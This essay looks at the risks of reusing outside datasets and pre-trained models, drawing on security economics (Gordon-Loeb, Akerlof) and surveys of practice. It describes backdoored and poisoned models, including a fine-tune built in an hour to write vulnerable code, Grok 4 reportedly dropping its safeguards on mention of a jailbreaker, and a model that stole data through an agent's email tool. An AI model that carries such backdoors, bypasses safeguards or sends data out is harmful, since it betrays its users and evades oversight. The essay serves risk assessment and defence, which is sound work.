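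The 37% limit does not always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a function that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but for which the best investment is almost 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the share can come close to 100%. Willemson started from the idea that some measures remove a threat completely at a fixed price. Cutting an agent off from the internet is similar because it blocks every attack that needs to send data out, and it may be worth far more than 37% of the expected loss.

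Several other assumptions of the Gordon-Loeb model also fit reused datasets and pre-trained models badly. It assumes that every extra dollar lowers the risk a little, but a firm can spend $10,000 on a scanner that looks for the wrong kind of backdoor and not lower its risk at all. It also excludes catastrophic losses and cases where a single investment protects several sets of information with correlated risks. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge these limits and add that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. Their formula is therefore more useful as a warning against unlimited spending than as a way to set a budget.

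### Why firms may spend too little

Gordon and Loeb count only the firm's own loss. Suppose a compromise would do $5 million of harm, of which customers would bear $4 million. For a $50,000 saving, the firm would then accept up to 5 percentage points of added risk, although the full harm justifies only 1. If reuse adds 3 points, the firm gains $20,000 on average, while the firm and its customers together lose $100,000.

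Cash machines are a real example of this problem. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compares countries with different rules for disputed withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The European Union's new liability rules may give makers of AI products an incentive like that of the American banks, at least for harm that victims can trace to the product.

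Buyers also can't see how secure a dataset is, which makes it hard for careful suppliers to charge for their care. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains this problem using the example of second-hand cars. Sellers know whether a car is good, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls and buyers offer even less.

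In Akerlof's mathematical example, the market disappears. The quality *x* of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at *x*, and a buyer would value the same car at 1.5*x*. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with a quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer. Nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

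The same thing could happen with training data. In another invented example, a careful supplier needs $60,000 to produce a dataset and a careless one needs $40,000. Buyers would pay $70,000 for the careful version and $45,000 for the careless one if they could tell them apart. Since they can't, and half the suppliers are careless, they offer the average, $57,500. Careful suppliers lose money at that price, so they leave the market or become careless too.

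A used-car seller knows when a car is bad, but a dataset supplier may not know that somebody has poisoned its data. The supplier does know how much it spends on security, which the buyer can't see. The price of a free model can't fall, but a publisher who spends months checking a model may still get no more downloads than one who checks nothing.

Independent evaluation could help if the evaluator works for the buyer. Anderson describes an older American scheme in which the government evaluated the products it intended to use. Under later schemes the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, and could shop around for whoever would ask the fewest questions. A certificate for a dataset or model would have the same weakness if the publisher paid for it.

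### What organisations do

In interviews from the field's early years, few organisations reported any protection against such attacks. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, spoke to developers and security staff at 28 organisations, including large companies, public bodies and smaller firms. Only two of the 28 built their machine-learning systems from scratch, and only three said they secured their systems. One analyst, who worried more about phishing and ordinary malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

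Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, more than chose any other attack, and none chose an attack on the supply chain. However, four chose backdoored models, a threat that overlaps with supply-chain attacks, and the researchers cited the same paper as an example of both. Many security analysts assumed that software from companies such as Google and Facebook had already been tested against attacks. The average company was probably less prepared than those surveyed, because the sample contained no start-ups and most of the organisations worked in fields where security is especially important.

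In September 2024, participants at an industry meeting agreed unanimously that securing the supply chain of language models should be a priority. According to the meeting's report, *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), one participant said that verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed publisher was an open problem. The standard for signing whole model packages appeared in June 2025.

People who are familiar with models can still misjudge particular risks. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a survey of 62 people, most of whom had loaded or shared models, who were not told that it was about security. Participants saw pairs of code samples that differed only in whether a safety setting was on, and the setting clearly changed how safe they thought the code was. People may trust such a setting too much, since it does not protect against a backdoor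 in the weights. The researchers call their findings indicative because the sample was small, and they recruited partly through social media.

Nguyen and colleagues found more than 21,000 references to models that a security database had flagged, across more than 5,000 open-source projects. Outside test files, developers who used these models often relied on permissive default settings or switched safeguards off. Private companies may be more careful than volunteer developers. But the study also found 185 software packages linked to projects that referred to flagged models, and companies may install such packages without noticing the model.

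### Avoid, share or contain

Some experts would avoid outside data and models where a failure could kill someone, as Berghoff and colleagues at Germany's BSI advised in 2020. The decision rule supports this when the loss is huge and cannot be contained. With $1 million to save and $500 million to lose, the added risk must be below 0.2 percentage points, and firms would need about 1,500 clean cases to show that it is. But Berghoff and colleagues did not think that avoiding outside material was enough. They concluded that developers have to combine several measures at different levels, because attackers can adapt to any single published defence.

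Others prefer well-known components because many people have already used and examined them. Researchers have published lists of labeling errors in popular datasets, users can compare a download of a famous model with the official copy, and news of a problem spreads quickly.

Popularity is much weaker protection against a flaw that somebody has hidden. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which does not follow from the other figures.) The odds are no better for a planted backdoor, because the attacker already knows the trigger. Each user may also assume that somebody else has checked, as the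 analysts in the 2020 interviews did.

A third approach is to assume that any model may be compromised and limit the harm it can do. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write from plain-language instructions, supports part of this view. It points out that developers can check an agent's stored memory entry by entry and restore it to a known clean state, but can't do either with a model's weights. Even a model trained to write secure code could be poisoned, so its code still needs outside checks.

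A major advantage of containment is that it doesn't depend on estimating the chance of a backdoor. It also protects against honest mistakes and against attackers who hijack a clean model. But it makes an agent less useful, because an agent without internet access can't look anything up. It also can't prevent harm that comes from the answer itself, such as a wrong diagnosis given to a patient.

### The risks of in-house work

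An organisation that produces all its own data and models closes some routes of attack, but not all. Banerjee lists stolen staff passwords, insiders and public data that was poisoned before the company collected it as remaining risks. An intruder who reaches the servers that run the finished model can replace it with another, and then the quality of the training data makes no difference. Banerjee recommends signed training records and regular checks of the running model against a known hash.

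An insider would need little money or time. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear took about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model write vulnerable code. She used ten training examples, and the behaviour carried over to new requests and unfamiliar subjects. The controlled studies of poisoned datasets involved far more poisoned examples, but those were mixed with clean data, whereas someone who runs the fine-tuning can train on poisoned examples alone. The news report does not give a success rate.

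According to Banerjee, xAI's model Grok 4 dropped its safeguards when a prompt mentioned the security researcher Pliny the Liberator in a certain way. The model had been trained on public posts from X, where Pliny had shared many tricks for getting round safety rules. Nobody seems to have intended this. This is an anecdote, not a controlled test, but it suggests that a model trained from scratch can still acquire a backdoor from text that strangers posted.

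A developer who trains a model in-house can run a test that the user of a downloaded model can't. Banerjee suggests running all the training data through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If a poisoned example contains the trigger, the model should react to it, and the developer learns the trigger and what it does. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about a third of the computing used for training. The developer needs an untampered copy of the data and some idea of what misbehaviour to look for, and the test fails if the trigger never appears in the data.

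### Three systems compared

The right choice depends on what a compromised system could do and whether anything outside the model can limit the damage. The table applies the decision rule to three systems, using invented figures. The benefit is what the organisation gains from reuse after paying for checks, and the limit is the added risk that would cancel that gain.

| System | Benefit | Loss without safeguards | Limit | Loss with safeguards | Limit |
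|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging tool | $400,000 | $20 million | 2 points | $10 million | 4 points |
| Company coding agent | $300,000 | $15 million | 2 points | $600,000 | 50 points |
| Small firm's text classifier | $8,000 | $500,000 | 1.6 points | $20,000 | 40 points |

The medical tool looks for tumours in scans. Its main danger is a wrong answer, which cutting it off from the internet doesn't prevent. A doctor who reads every scan before seeing the tool's result would catch some of the mistakes, but that would remove much of the reason for having the tool. The case for avoiding outside material is therefore strongest here, at least for the scans and their labels. The developer can license scans from known hospitals, have specialists label them, and test the tool on scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. This test can expose accidental flaws, which are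 probably more likely here than a backdoor.

Almost no company can train its own coding agent, so avoiding outside models would mean giving up the whole benefit. A company that chooses a closed model from a large developer still has to trust that developer, because it can't inspect the weights. Limiting the agent's access reduces the risk much more. Antipov describes an experiment by David Kaplan, who works on AI security at the company Origin. Kaplan built a model that stole data during drug-development work by sending it out through the agent's email tool. An agent without an email tool could not have done this. The company should also have people and separate programs check the code before using it, since *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that asking a model for secure code does not solve the problem.

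The small firm wants to sort customer messages into happy and unhappy ones. A wrong label would do it almost no harm, so a backdoor in the weights is hardly worth worrying about. The model file is a bigger risk. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model for this task that has been downloaded more than 655,000 times. A security database has flagged it because loading it could run a program on the user's computer. They found references to the model in 449 open-source projects, and other developers had fine-tuned 24 models from it. The flag does not prove that anyone was harmed, but the firm can avoid the danger at little expense by choosing a model that stores its weights in the safetensors format and needs no custom code, and by running it on a computer that holds no passwords and no customer records except the messages.
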